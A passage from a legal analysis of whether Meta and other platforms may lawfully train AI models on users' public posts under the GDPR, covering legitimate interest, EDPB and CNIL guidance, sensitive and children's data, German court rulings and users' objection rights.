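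The law is open to interpretation on how much of a loss Meta must accept. In the 2023 judgment, the CJEU wrote that processing must be "strictly necessary", and noyb infers that a better or more convenient result for the company is not enough. But the Court also said that an alternative counts only if it achieves the aim "just as effectively". Meta can rely on that phrase if requiring consent makes its regional assistant noticeably worse. If the difference is too small for users to notice, the critics have the stronger argument on necessity, and Meta would fail the test before any balancing began.

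### What a valid request would involve

Consent must be freely given, so adding a consent button would not end the dispute. The CJEU held in 2023 that users of a dominant network can validly consent, but that the network must prove they did so freely, which its dominance makes harder. Users must be able to refuse a particular use of their data without leaving the service, so the network must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

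Facebook could easily offer a version of its service without AI training, since it can show people their friends' photos whether or not it trains on them. That would make it difficult for Meta to justify charging a fee for that version. Users who refuse consent for advertising may reduce the income that pays for the network, but the network can run without using their posts for training. A platform could probably get more users to agree by charging those who refuse, or by asking repeatedly until they give in, but the more it did so, the weaker their consent would be in law.

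## The regulators' position that each case must be assessed

European regulators accept legitimate interest as a basis for training on users' posts if the company has put its own plan through the three-step test, documented the result and can defend it. They recognise no general right to train on posts and no general duty to ask users first. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) gives the fullest account of this position. The board adopted it on 17 December 2024 in reply to questions from the DPC about data from outside sources and a platform's own data.

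### A lawful interest, including a commercial one

In the EDPB's view, developing a chatbot to assist users or a system to detect fraud can pass the first step. Other laws can rule an interest out, and the EDPB mentions as examples the EU's bans on advertising targeted at minors and on manipulative AI systems.

In October 2024, the CJEU ruled on commercial interests in *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (C-621/22). A Dutch tennis federation had sold its members' contact details to a sports shop and a lottery company without the members' consent. The Dutch regulator fined the federation €525,000 and argued in court that only interests laid down in law count as legitimate. The Court disagreed and held that any interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to the law.

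The federation succeeded only in part. The CJEU pointed out that the federation could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they agreed. Asking might be the least intrusive method and serve the federation's interest equally well, although the Dutch court had to check this. The CJEU's reasoning supports noyb's proposal that Meta ask its users.

Meta's situation differs from the tennis federation's in that a developer needs a large and varied collection of data, so it may lose more when many people refuse. If half the federation's members agree, it can still sell their details, and each address is worth as much as before. A platform that relies on this difference should have evidence of how large it is. The EDPB cites the tennis ruling when it notes that the less intrusive options may depend on whether a company has a direct relationship with the people concerned. It adds, however,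 that the Court was dealing with disclosure to third parties.

EU Law Analysis (2024), a legal blog, notes that under the EDPB's draft general guidelines on legitimate interest, a company's interest should also relate to its actual activities. The blog takes this to mean that a commercial company may pursue only commercial interests. On that reading, Meta could not claim Europe's leadership in AI as its own interest, although the Cologne court gave that goal some weight.

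### How regulators judge necessity

The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if a model trained without it would serve the purpose. It tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of data. Measures that make people harder to identify can help a company pass this necessity test, even if they don't make the data anonymous.

The EDPB is less clear about how good an alternative has to be. In the main text it looks for one that works "just as effectively", the standard the Court also used in the tennis case. But in a footnote it quotes an adviser to the Court, who wrote in a 2008 case about a German register of foreign residents that an alternative need only perform adequately. If a slightly worse regional chatbot let Meta leave out old posts, Meta might have to accept it under the adviser's standard, but probably not under the Court's. The Court's wording carries more weight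 because an adviser's opinion is not binding.

### What people could expect

The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, refer to what a person could reasonably expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" of the data. For a post from 2012, that points to 2012. The EDPB asks regulators to consider, among other things:

- whether the person had made the data public;
- the person's relationship with the company, and the nature of the service;
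- the privacy settings on offer;
- the possible further uses of the model;
- whether the person even knows that the data is online.

The EDPB considers it helpful to tell users about the training, but this does not by itself mean that they reasonably expect it, even if the company meets all its transparency duties and describes the training in its privacy policy. This weakens the Cologne court's view that people could expect training on posts from 26 June 2024 onwards because Meta had announced it. Wide press coverage is better evidence of what users expect than a clause in a policy, but a regulator following the EDPB would also look at the rest of the context.

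In its July 2026 draft on web scraping, the EDPB adds two contrasting examples. People who post on an open platform that warns them about scraping can reasonably expect outside developers to train on their content. People cannot reasonably expect this if the platform blocks scrapers and says it does not allow the use of their data for AI. By analogy, a platform that promised to keep outside developers away would presumably also raise its users' expectations of its own conduct.

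### Measures that can tip the balance

If users' interests seem to outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards and weigh the two again. The EDPB counts only measures that go beyond what the GDPR already requires. A platform earns no credit for leaving out data it does not need, because data minimisation obliges it to do that anyway. Its suggestions for the training stage include:

- replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones;
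- leaving a reasonable period between collecting the data and using it, so that people can exercise their rights;
- offering an unconditional opt-out before the processing starts;
- deleting data on request even where Article 17 does not require it;
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data;
- informing people through media campaigns as well as formal notices.

Meta's 2025 plan included several of these mitigating measures, which may help explain why the DPC let it go ahead. Users already have a right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR, so Meta's opt-out counts as a mitigating measure only to the extent that it goes beyond that right.

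### The French regulator's examples

CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, published its recommendations on legitimate interest and AI on 19 June 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *CNIL publishes recommendations on legitimate interest as a legal basis*. The English version, CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), follows the same three steps but gives more guidance on weighing the interests. A precisely defined interest weighs more than a broad one such as "providing new services to its users". Benefits to others also count, so a company can cite a speech-recognition tool's value to people with disabilities, or an open model's value to researchers, if it provides adequate safeguards.

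One of CNIL's examples describes a developer that CNIL thinks is unlikely to pass the balancing test. The developer collects images indiscriminately from many websites, including pornographic sites, to train an image generator. It takes no steps to stop the model from memorising particular training examples, and it describes its purpose only as new services.

In another CNIL example, a social network runs a forum whose main purpose is to make users' exchanges freely accessible. The network trains a chatbot to search the posts and summarise the answers. It uses only what people have clearly made public and lets them opt out in advance through a notice on its homepage. CNIL says that such a network will generally pass the assessment.

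This is the closest any of these regulators has come to deciding the dispute about platforms in general terms, and it favours the opt-out. A forum user who answers a stranger's question wants people to find the answer, and the chatbot helps them do so. Meta's case is harder because someone who shared a holiday photo on Instagram had no such aim, and Meta's assistant does far more than search old posts. CNIL adds that a network that did not originally tell users about this purpose must also check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, and that the Digital Markets Act may separately require consent.

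CNIL is stricter about private exchanges. If an online coaching service wants to train a chatbot on conversations between clients and coaches, it needs the clients' consent, because clients expect those conversations to be confidential.

### A holiday photo from 2012

Suppose a woman posted a public photo in 2012 of herself and a friend on a beach, with the friend's full name in the caption. The platform now wants to use this photo and many others to train a model that describes pictures aloud to blind users. It has notified its users and offers an unconditional opt-out for several weeks before training.

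The platform's interest is lawful and specific, and the product would benefit people with disabilities, so the interest should count as legitimate and carry some weight when balanced against users' rights.

Necessity is harder to show. Training the model to recognise a beach and two people sitting on it does not require the friend's name, so the platform should delete the name or replace it with an invented one. The photo would still be personal data because it shows both faces. The platform must also explain why it needs photos from 2012. It is reasonable to ask this about old photos as a group, but not useful to ask it about one particular photo, as the Cologne court found with single posts. Mahajan and colleagues did not compare old photos with new ones, but they found that random samples were nearly interchangeable, which suggests that a platform with plenty of recent pictures may not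 need the old ones. The platform would have a better case for using them if blind users wanted descriptions of their own old albums, which show the phones, cars and shop signs of the time.

The woman's expectations count against the platform in the balancing test, because hardly anyone in 2012 foresaw this use. It helps the platform that she made the photo public, that it can contact her, and that a model that only describes pictures is unlikely to show her face to strangers. If the notice reached her, the opt-out could decide the test in the platform's favour. The friend is in a weaker position because she did not post the photo and may have no account through which to receive the notice. Removing the friend's name reduces the risk to her but gives her no control over whether the photo is used.

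On these facts, the platform would probably pass the assessment for the woman if it can show that it needs old photos. The result for her friend is less certain. The table shows how other facts might change the assessment under the EDPB's and CNIL's criteria.

| Change in the facts | Step most affected | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The platform says only that it wants to develop "new services" | Interest | The interest may be too vague to qualify, and would carry little weight |
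| The caption stays in the training data with the friend's name | Necessity | The platform fails as regards the name |
| Recent photos would train the model equally well | Necessity | The platform should leave out photos from 2012 |
| The model generates realistic pictures of people | Balancing | The risk to both women rises, so the platform needs strong measures against memorisation and misuse |
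| Only friends could see the photo | Balancing | The platform's case becomes much weaker |
| The woman has not opened her account since 2015 | Balancing | The opt-out counts for little if no notice reaches her |
| An outside company scraped the photo despite a technical block | Balancing | CNIL would consider the use outside her reasonable expectations |

The July 2026 draft similarly warns developers of generative tools, using the example of an organisation that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator without extra measures to protect the data or prevent malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest. Public availability alone would not allow the developer of the image generator in the table to rely on it either.

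### What follows if the training was unlawful

If the platform trains anyway and a regulator later finds that it had no legal basis for using the 2012 photos, the regulator could, according to the EDPB, fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator could order the company to delete the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. It would consider the risks to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. It could also consider an offer by the company to retrain the model without the photos, which would usually be less drastic than deletion.

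The effect of a breach in training on the model's later use depends on what the model contains and who runs it. If the model still contains personal data and the company that trained it also runs it, regulators must decide in each case how far the breach affects the later use. A company that relies on legitimate interest to run the model would have to count the breach against itself in a new balancing test.

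If a company runs another developer's model and the model contains personal data, the company must make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it unlawfully. The EDPB expects a more thorough check where the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. The company could not ignore a finding by a regulator or court that the training was unlawful. A small business that downloads an open model cannot inspect the training data, so such a finding may be its only practical warning.

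The EDPB separately addresses whether a model is anonymous. If it is, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make the later use unlawful. A company could therefore keep the commercial benefit of posts it had no right to use. But regulators can still penalise the training, and the EDPB does not rule out corrective orders.

### How the Irish regulator applies the test

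Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) applies these criteria mainly in voluntary discussions with companies before a launch, an arrangement it calls a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". According to LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025), LinkedIn told the DPC about its training plans in March 2025, about eight months before training began.

In September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) published a report on its AI work and announced that it had dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies involved included Apple, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. According to a deputy commissioner's figures, reported by Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounts for a quarter of the regulator's dealings with companies. Generative AI accounts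 for 79% of that quarter, or about a fifth of all dealings with companies.

Most of the discussions about AI ended in recommendations. Transparency was an issue in 72% of the supervision team's "decisions" (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*), which presumably means its recommendations. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as the risk that fraudsters who knew about a detection system might evade it. The DPC told companies that informing people after processing their data does not make up for failing to inform them beforehand. It also criticised notices that are hard to find or that belong to features people do not use.

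The Data Protection Commission (DPC) names the use of legitimate interest for AI training as one of its main concerns. It says its discussions led to significant improvements in how companies handle legal basis, data minimisation and the protection of children. One of its commissioners explained in April 2026 that companies do the balancing test first, and the regulator can then review whether they did it correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*).

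The Data Protection Commission (DPC) treats objection as a continuing right. In December 2026, it reminded people in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that they may opt out of AI training, and encouraged them to study each company's policies and opt-out procedure.

### Whether the test leaves companies too uncertain

A company can follow all this guidance and still not know whether its training is lawful, because the EDPB lists factors to consider without saying how much weight to give each one. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues at the law firm Bird & Bird welcomed the 2024 opinion's confirmation that legitimate interest is available as a legal basis. But they had hoped for practical solutions, and judged that companies were only "partway there".

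Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticizes the July 2026 draft for not always adjusting its requirements to the technical limits that the EDPB acknowledges. The EDPB accepts that developers may not know exactly what personal data they have scraped, and that making a model unlearn data is difficult. Yet it wants developers, for instance, to decide before scraping which personal data they do not need.

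The usual reply is that incomplete guidance is still useful. Wouter Seinen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *EU guidance helps clarify AI web scraping requirements*, says the draft gives greater certainty, though it does not answer every question. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank that argues from a business perspective, also sees advantages in a flexible test. Its *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025) maintains that legitimate interest is often the most appropriate basis for AI training, and collects data-protection officers' experience of carrying out the assessment. A fixed rule would be more predictable, but it would have to treat the tool for blind users and the image generator alike, or draw distinctions that technology might soon make obsolete.

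This reply works better for developers who scrape the web than for social networks. The EDPB's July 2026 draft includes, almost word for word, CNIL's example of a text model that passes because its developer uses only openly accessible sources and adds safeguards. The draft excludes a platform's own data, so it has no equivalent of CNIL's forum example. A network with 15 years of users' photos therefore has general criteria from the EDPB and one favourable example from France, about a rather different service. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB. The final version could add examples, but platforms' own data would still fall outside its scope.

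### Whether private discussions leave too little to challenge

Another objection to the DPC's method is that a recommendation to a company leaves users without a binding decision to challenge in court and other regulators without a draft decision to dispute before the EDPB.

The DPC's record makes the lack of a draft decision more important. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, found in 2023 that the EDPB had overruled three quarters of the DPC's decisions in EU-wide cases over five years, demanding tougher enforcement (The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023)). The EDPB had overruled only one other country's regulator, and only once. The figures predate the disputes about AI training, but they suggest that a formal decision on Meta's plan might have become stricter after the other regulators voted on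 it.

The lack of formal decisions also affects companies that use other developers' models. The EDPB tells them to look for findings of unlawful training, but private discussions that end in recommendations produce no such findings. A business can therefore infer very little from the absence of a finding about whether the model it has downloaded is lawful.

The DPC's defenders can answer that timing matters more than formality, because a recommendation that keeps someone's data out of a model may protect that person better than a fine several years later. The DPC also could not have discussed 180 products in five years through formal inquiries. It says it is ready to intervene urgently when a company does not deal with the risks. Its December 2026 statement that training on private communications breaches the GDPR shows that private discussions can lead to a clear public position. Users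 keep their right to complain to a regulator or sue the company.

These are good reasons for talking to companies early, but not for keeping the results confidential. The EDPB tells regulators to consider whether a company has published its balancing test, at least when they investigate a model already in use. CNIL recommends publishing impact assessments, with trade secrets removed if necessary. If platforms published their balancing tests before training, and the DPC published its recommendations alongside them, users and other regulators could dispute the reasoning while there was still time to keep posts out of the model.

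## Sensitive data, children and people who did not post

Legitimate interest may justify training on an ordinary holiday photo, but if a post reveals someone's religion, health or sexual orientation, the platform also needs one of the ten exceptions to the ban on processing such special category data in Article 9 of the GDPR.

The case for an opt-out is weakest for sensitive data, because a collection of billions of posts is bound to contain some. The Cologne court considered this certain when it allowed Meta's training in May 2025. Its reasons for allowing the training anyway conflict with what a second German court wrote three months later, and a CJEU judgment of December 2025 has made those reasons harder to defend.

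### How much counts as sensitive

A post can be sensitive even if it only implies a sensitive fact. In August 2022 the CJEU ruled on a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published online officials' declarations of interests, which named their spouses and partners (C-184/20). The Court held that publishing a partner's name was processing of special category data because the name can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. Two years later, in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), it treated customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* concludes from these cases that the mere possibility of inferring a protected characteristic triggers the ban on processing such data.

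By that standard, a wedding photo can be sensitive data. *Inadmissibility of Meta's processing of social media data for AI training* (Gross, 2025), a legal opinion by a Berlin lawyer, gives other examples from Facebook and Instagram, including religious holiday greetings, membership of political groups and requests for support during an illness.

In its 2023 Meta judgment (C-252/21), the CJEU held that the Article 9 ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company wants to learn it. A developer therefore cannot avoid the ban by saying it is only interested in how people write.

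Under the same judgment, if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the entire dataset as soon as it contains one sensitive item to which no exception applies. Read literally, this rule could make a collection of a billion posts unlawful because one of them mentions a neighbour's cancer.

A platform can filter the posts it already holds before training, but filters are unlikely to find all the sensitive ones, because sensitivity often depends on context. A program that searches for the names of diseases would miss a photo of someone wearing a hospital wristband. If 1% of a billion posts were sensitive and a filter caught 99% of those, 100,000 sensitive posts would remain in the dataset. Filtering reduces the number of people affected, but under the literal rule the platform would still need an exception.

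### What people have "manifestly made public"

The exception Meta relied on in Cologne covers data that the person concerned has "manifestly made public". According to the CJEU, the person must have intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. The Cologne judges thought users do this when they post about themselves publicly, because the average user must know that anyone can read such posts and find them through search engines.

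Gross disagrees, arguing that people on social networks usually address a limited audience, that posts are often public only because of default settings, and that nobody publishes a post so that others can reuse it without restriction. The last argument is weak because the exception depends on whether people made the information public, not on whether they agreed to each later use. His point about default settings is stronger. In the 2023 case, which concerned what people do on websites and apps, the CJEU required users to have chosen public visibility in their settings with full knowledge of the facts. Someone who never opened the settings may not have made that choice.

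Even where the exception applies, it has limits. The CJEU held in October 2024 (C-446/21) that Max Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not allow Facebook to use *other* data about his orientation for advertising. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-446/21, Schrems/Meta* concludes more broadly that purpose limitation and proportionality restrict the exception even when its conditions are met. The company also needs a legal basis under Article 6, as the EDPB stressed in a passage that Korff (2024) quotes. Sensitive posts that people publish about themselves therefore have to pass the three-step test like any others.

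### One photo from a Pride march

Suppose a woman posts a public photo of herself and a tagged friend at a Pride march, with a stranger's face clearly recognisable behind them. A regulator would probably treat the photo as sensitive data about all three people, because viewers may infer their sexual orientation. The inference may be wrong, since many people attend to support a friend or relative, but that makes no difference in law.

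| | Woman who posted | Tagged friend | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestly made public by this person? | Probably, if she knowingly chose a public setting | No, unless she also displayed it publicly herself | No |
| What the platform needs under the text of the GDPR | To pass the three-step test | The friend's explicit consent | The stranger's explicit consent |
| When the ban applies, according to the Cologne court | It does not apply | After the friend asks for removal | After the stranger asks for removal |
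| Effect of this person's own objection through Meta's form | Keeps her post out of future training | Does not cover the woman's post | Does not cover the woman's post |

A friend named in a photo has not made it public just because someone else attached her name to it. If she then shares it on her own public profile, the platform could argue that she has. A stranger photographed in the street was willing to be seen there, but that is weak evidence that he intended to reveal his sexual orientation to everyone on the internet.

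The GDPR thus protects the friend and the stranger more strongly than the woman who posted, but they have less control in practice. Pesch found that Meta's information on objections warned users that the company may still train on data about people who have objected if it appears in someone else's public post or caption. She also writes that Meta has no procedure for objecting to what other accounts have shared. The friend can ask the woman to delete the photo or make it private, but the stranger probably does not know that it exists.

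### How the Cologne court got round the ban

The Cologne judges accepted that the exception does not cover what users post about others, because people can give up the protection of Article 9 only for themselves. They also acknowledged that the CJEU had refused to exempt companies that are not looking for sensitive information. But they held that where a developer does not target sensitive data, the ban needs "activation" and applies to information about a third party only once that person has asked for its removal from the post or the training data.

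The Cologne court's passage on activation relies on a 2019 CJEU judgment on search engines (C-136/17), in which four people had asked Google to remove links to pages about them. The CJEU held that Article 9 binds a search engine, but only within its responsibilities and powers, so it has to check a page after the person concerned makes a request. Freshfields, which defends the Cologne ruling, mistakenly traces the reasoning to the better-known *Google Spain* judgment of 2014.

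The judges also relied on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Its recitals acknowledge that developers train generative models on huge amounts of text and images, and such amounts inevitably include sensitive data. The legislators wanted Europe to lead in trustworthy AI but wrote no exception for this training, so the judges inferred that the legislators had not considered it unlawful. The judges distinguished the CJEU's stricter rulings because those cases concerned advertising and medicine orders. But they were not certain, and said that a court hearing the main proceedings would have to consider referring the question to the CJEU.

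The best argument for the Cologne solution is that if Article 9 applied literally, hardly anyone in Europe could train a large model on public posts or web pages, however careful they were. The CJEU faced a similar problem with search engines and interpreted the ban so that they could keep operating.

The comparison between Meta and search engines is weak. A woman can search for her own name, find a page about her illness and ask Google to remove the link, but she cannot look through Meta's training data. Meta is also in a better position to check posts before training, because it stores them itself and decides which ones to use, while a search engine indexes pages that others control.

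The argument from the Artificial Intelligence Act could equally support the opposite conclusion. The Act lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, which suggests that legislators would have written a broader exception if they had wanted one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that remains in training sets, which also suggests that the present text may not be enough.

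Pesch calls the court's treatment of sensitive data the most irritating part of the judgment. She argues that a relaxed reading of the law is particularly inappropriate for a general-purpose model such as Llama, because companies or authorities could use it for hiring or administrative decisions. Sensitive data in training can produce unforeseen biases. A biased hiring tool can harm applicants even if, as the judges reasoned, Meta was not looking for sensitive information.

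### The second German court

The Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein took a different view of Article 9 in August 2025, when it dismissed the Dutch foundation SOMI's application as too late. In PPC Land's translation, the judges wrote that Article 9 in principle prohibits processing sensitive data about non-users that users published without those people's consent, and that no balancing of interests under Article 6 could justify it. They thought Meta's training would "in all probability" involve such a violation, and noted that the Hamburg commissioner had made the same point at the hearing.

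The Schleswig judges also wrote that, unlike with a search engine, not everyone affected can find out whether a developer is unlawfully using their data or pictures. A ban that starts only when someone makes a request would therefore protect very few people.

These remarks did not decide the case and do not bind other courts. PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections* presents them as confirmed violations, but the court expressly left open whether SOMI's application was otherwise justified. The remarks do show that judges who looked at the same training found the ordinary reading of Article 9 more convincing.

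### What *Russmedia* changes

On 2 December 2025 the CJEU decided *Russmedia* (C-492/23), a case about an online marketplace in Romania. A user had placed a sexual advertisement containing a woman's picture and personal data without her consent. According to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*, she won at first, but an appeal court regarded the company as only a host, not responsible for the content.

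The CJEU held that the marketplace and the advertiser were joint controllers. Before publishing, the marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show that this person gave explicit consent or that another exception applies. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) notes that Article 9 covers even data that reveal someone's sex life only indirectly.

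Reed Smith describes this as a potential shift from reacting to complaints towards preventing unlawful publication. The Cologne court's theory of activation follows the older approach, letting the company proceed until someone complains. If a marketplace must check before it publishes a third party's sensitive data, it is hard to see why a social network should be free to train on such data until that person finds out and complains.

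Defenders of the Cologne ruling can rightly point out that the Romanian advertisement presented one identifiable woman to the public in a humiliating way, whereas training does not in itself show a person's photo to anyone. Checking who appears in billions of old photos would also be far harder than checking new advertisements. EU Law Analysis (2025) stresses that the Court relied on the specific facts, above all the presence of sensitive data, for which explicit consent is in effect necessary. But Meta's dataset also contains sensitive data, which is why the Court's ruling matters for training. The blog adds that the Court did not regard the required checks as general monitoring, which EU law forbids governments to impose on platforms.

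*Russmedia* probably weakens the Cologne reasoning without overturning it. The CJEU did not consider AI training, and it left the 2019 search-engine judgment in place. A future court will have to decide whether a platform that trains on its own users' posts is more like Google or the marketplace in *Russmedia*. Meta's control over the posts makes it more like the marketplace. Brandstätter (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that *Russmedia* would probably have much broader implications for platforms, including social media. Freshfields published its defence of the Cologne ruling six days after *Russmedia* but did not discuss the new judgment.

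Regulators have not settled the matter either. In its statement on AI agents, the DPC told companies only that training on special category data must fully comply with the GDPR.

### When a photo becomes biometric data

A photo of a face is personal data, but it is not automatically biometric data. Article 4 of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. The recitals explain that photographs meet this definition only when someone processes them in this way. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify a person.

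Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos from the internet, including social media, and turned each face into a numerical code. Police can upload a picture of an unknown person, and the program compares that face's code with the others and returns matching photos with links to their sources. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch regulator compared the codes to fingerprints and found that no exception allowed Clearview to collect them.

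A developer who trains a model to describe pictures may use the same photos without creating biometric data. The model learns what faces have in common, and the developer does not store a code for recognising each person later. Facebook has used photos in both ways. For years it created face templates to suggest whom users should tag, and in 2021 it announced that it would delete the templates of more than a billion people.

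Whether a company is processing biometric data depends on what it does with the model, so the answer can change after training. Meta's SEER image models could match a face to the most similar one in a second collection of photos. The researchers used this to compare results for men and women, but a company that used a similar model to identify someone would be processing biometric data.

Only the biometric category depends on whether data is processed to identify someone. A photo from a Pride march contains sensitive data because of what it suggests about the people in it, even if no program measures their faces.

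### Children in adults' posts

Meta trains only on public content from accounts whose owners are at least 18. This excludes a minor's own posts if she gave her real age, but not photos of her that her parents or football club have posted. Both German courts recognised this gap. Although Meta had taken precautions to exclude children's data, the Cologne court took children's photos into account when it balanced the interests. The Schleswig court found that Meta had not effectively prevented such data from entering the training set.

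Data are not special category data merely because they concern a child, although some press coverage of the Schleswig judgment did not clearly distinguish children's data from special category data. An ordinary photo of a boy on a swing falls under the three-step test, in which Article 6 calls for particular care with children. If the photo shows him in a hospital bed, Article 9 also applies.

Institutional accounts are a particular problem. Suppose a church kindergarten publishes photos of its nativity play on its public Facebook page. The photos could reveal the families' religion. The Schleswig judges assumed that an adult manages such a page, so Meta's age limit does not exclude it. The Cologne judges acknowledged that nobody can object on behalf of institutional accounts, including those of schools and kindergartens. The parents may have agreed to the kindergarten publishing the photos,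 but not to Meta training on them. Their only remedy may be to persuade the kindergarten to take the photos down.

The Cologne court still ruled in Meta's favour on the question of people who cannot object. According to BDK Advokati, it considered the intrusion relatively minor, partly because of Meta's safeguards, and thought specific harm unlikely. This reasoning is more convincing for a child in the background of a street scene than for one whose relatives have posted hundreds of photos of her since birth. The safeguards also leave children recognisable in photos because Meta does not obscure faces, according to heise online.

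There is little evidence of how well the filters work. Meta told the Schleswig court that its model was extremely unlikely to output personal data about private individuals, but conceded that it could happen. The judges inferred from this concession that such data must be in the model and in the training set. Neither their judgment nor the DPC's statement of May 2025 gives the share of children's photos or sensitive posts that the filters miss. An auditor could estimate it by counting those that remain in a random sample of the filtered data.

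The age limit also depends on Meta knowing how old its users are. Pesch points out that Meta does not effectively stop minors from opening adult accounts with a false date of birth, and has no effective way to protect those who do.

Even when users' dates of birth are accurate, the training data may include what they posted as children. Meta's notice covered accounts whose owners are now at least 18, and everything they had shared publicly since opening the account. Someone who joined Instagram at 13 in 2018 was about 20 when training began. Under the notice's wording, Meta could use the public posts she wrote at 13, unless it also filters by the owner's age at the time of posting. She can object as an adult, but only if she remembers or can still find what she made public as a child.

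## Whether objection and erasure still work after training

Much of the case for an opt-out depends on what a company can still undo when someone objects after training. That person's posts may have left traces in the stored training data, the trained model and the model's output. The rights to object and to erasure clearly cover personal data in the training data and the output, but regulators have disagreed about whether they cover the model.

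### What an objection to Meta covers

Suppose a woman in Hamburg objected on 10 June 2025, two weeks after Meta began training. She filled in a form in the Facebook app, where giving reasons was optional. The form takes a minute at most, according to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026), a Norwegian news report. A pop-up or an email then confirmed that Meta had accepted her objection.

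The table shows what she achieved, based on the answers that Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) gave users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

| Material | Effect of her objection |
|---|---|
| Public posts on her Facebook account | Meta leaves them out of future training |
| Public posts on an Instagram account linked to it in Meta's Accounts Centre | Meta leaves them out of future training |
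| Public posts on an unlinked account | None; she must object separately |
| Training on her posts between 27 May and 10 June | None |
| Photos of her on a friend's account | None, unless the friend also objects or deletes them |
| Information about her from the open web or from companies that license data to Meta | None; a separate form asks for more detail and supporting documents |
| Her conversations with Meta's chatbot | None; Meta offers no way to object |

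If Meta relies on legitimate interest to train on chatbot conversations, the lack of any way to object is hard to reconcile with Article 21, which gives users that right whether or not a company provides a form.

Photos on other people's accounts are a larger gap. Article 21 covers personal data "concerning him or her", whoever posted it, so Meta's form is narrower than the right to object. A simple text search could find the photos in which the woman's friend tagged her or wrote her full name. Meta could fairly reply that it cannot find every other photo of her, because searching untagged photos for her face would mean identifying her biometrically, which Article 9 generally prohibits.

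Tobias Judin, who heads the international section of Norway's data-protection regulator, told Digi.no's news agency that people can hardly ever be certain that Meta is not training on their data, even if they have filled in the form and deleted their accounts. The Irish case about Meta's practice was still pending at the start of November 2026.

The objection forms have had faults. The first version, which noyb tested in 2024, was cumbersome. The Data Protection Commission later listed among the improvements that the forms worked inside the apps and in every European jurisdiction, so presumably they had not always done so. The HmbBfDI advised anyone who had objected in 2024 but received no confirmation to object again.

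In October 2026 Cole, whose accounts are American, tried the form through connections that made her appear to be in London and then in Belgium. Both times she got a notice that the form was available only in certain regions. This suggests that Meta goes by the account's home region, which could exclude someone who opened an account in Boston and later moved to Berlin. It is not evidence that the form fails for Europeans.

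### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If a model contains the woman's personal data, Meta processes that data whenever it stores or runs the model, so she can object to that processing too. Otherwise, her rights apply only to the training data and the model's output.

Hamburg's authority took the second view of language models in a discussion paper, HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). Its argument has four steps:

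1. Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller".
2. The model stores numerical relationships between tokens, such as how often "ller" follows "Mü", and not the sentences themselves.
3. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or describe one. A token does neither, and nor does a relationship between tokens.
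4. The contents of the model therefore do not "relate" to anyone, so it makes no difference who might be able to identify whom.

The conclusion limits people's rights considerably. If a company's chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can demand access to the input and output, or their correction or erasure, but not a change to the model.

The third step is the weak one, because a hard drive also stores a letter as numbers, none of which is about anyone when taken alone. The HmbBfDI anticipated a similar comparison, with encryption, and replied that a key restores an encrypted text completely, while no key restores a model's whole training set. That is true, but the woman's rights depend on whether someone can recover the part about her, not the whole set.

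The EDPB (2024) rejected Hamburg's general conclusion five months later. In its view, information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and it can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from it, and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data. This assessment must take into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. A model therefore fails the test if someone could extract one person's phone number by such means, even if no one else's data is recoverable.

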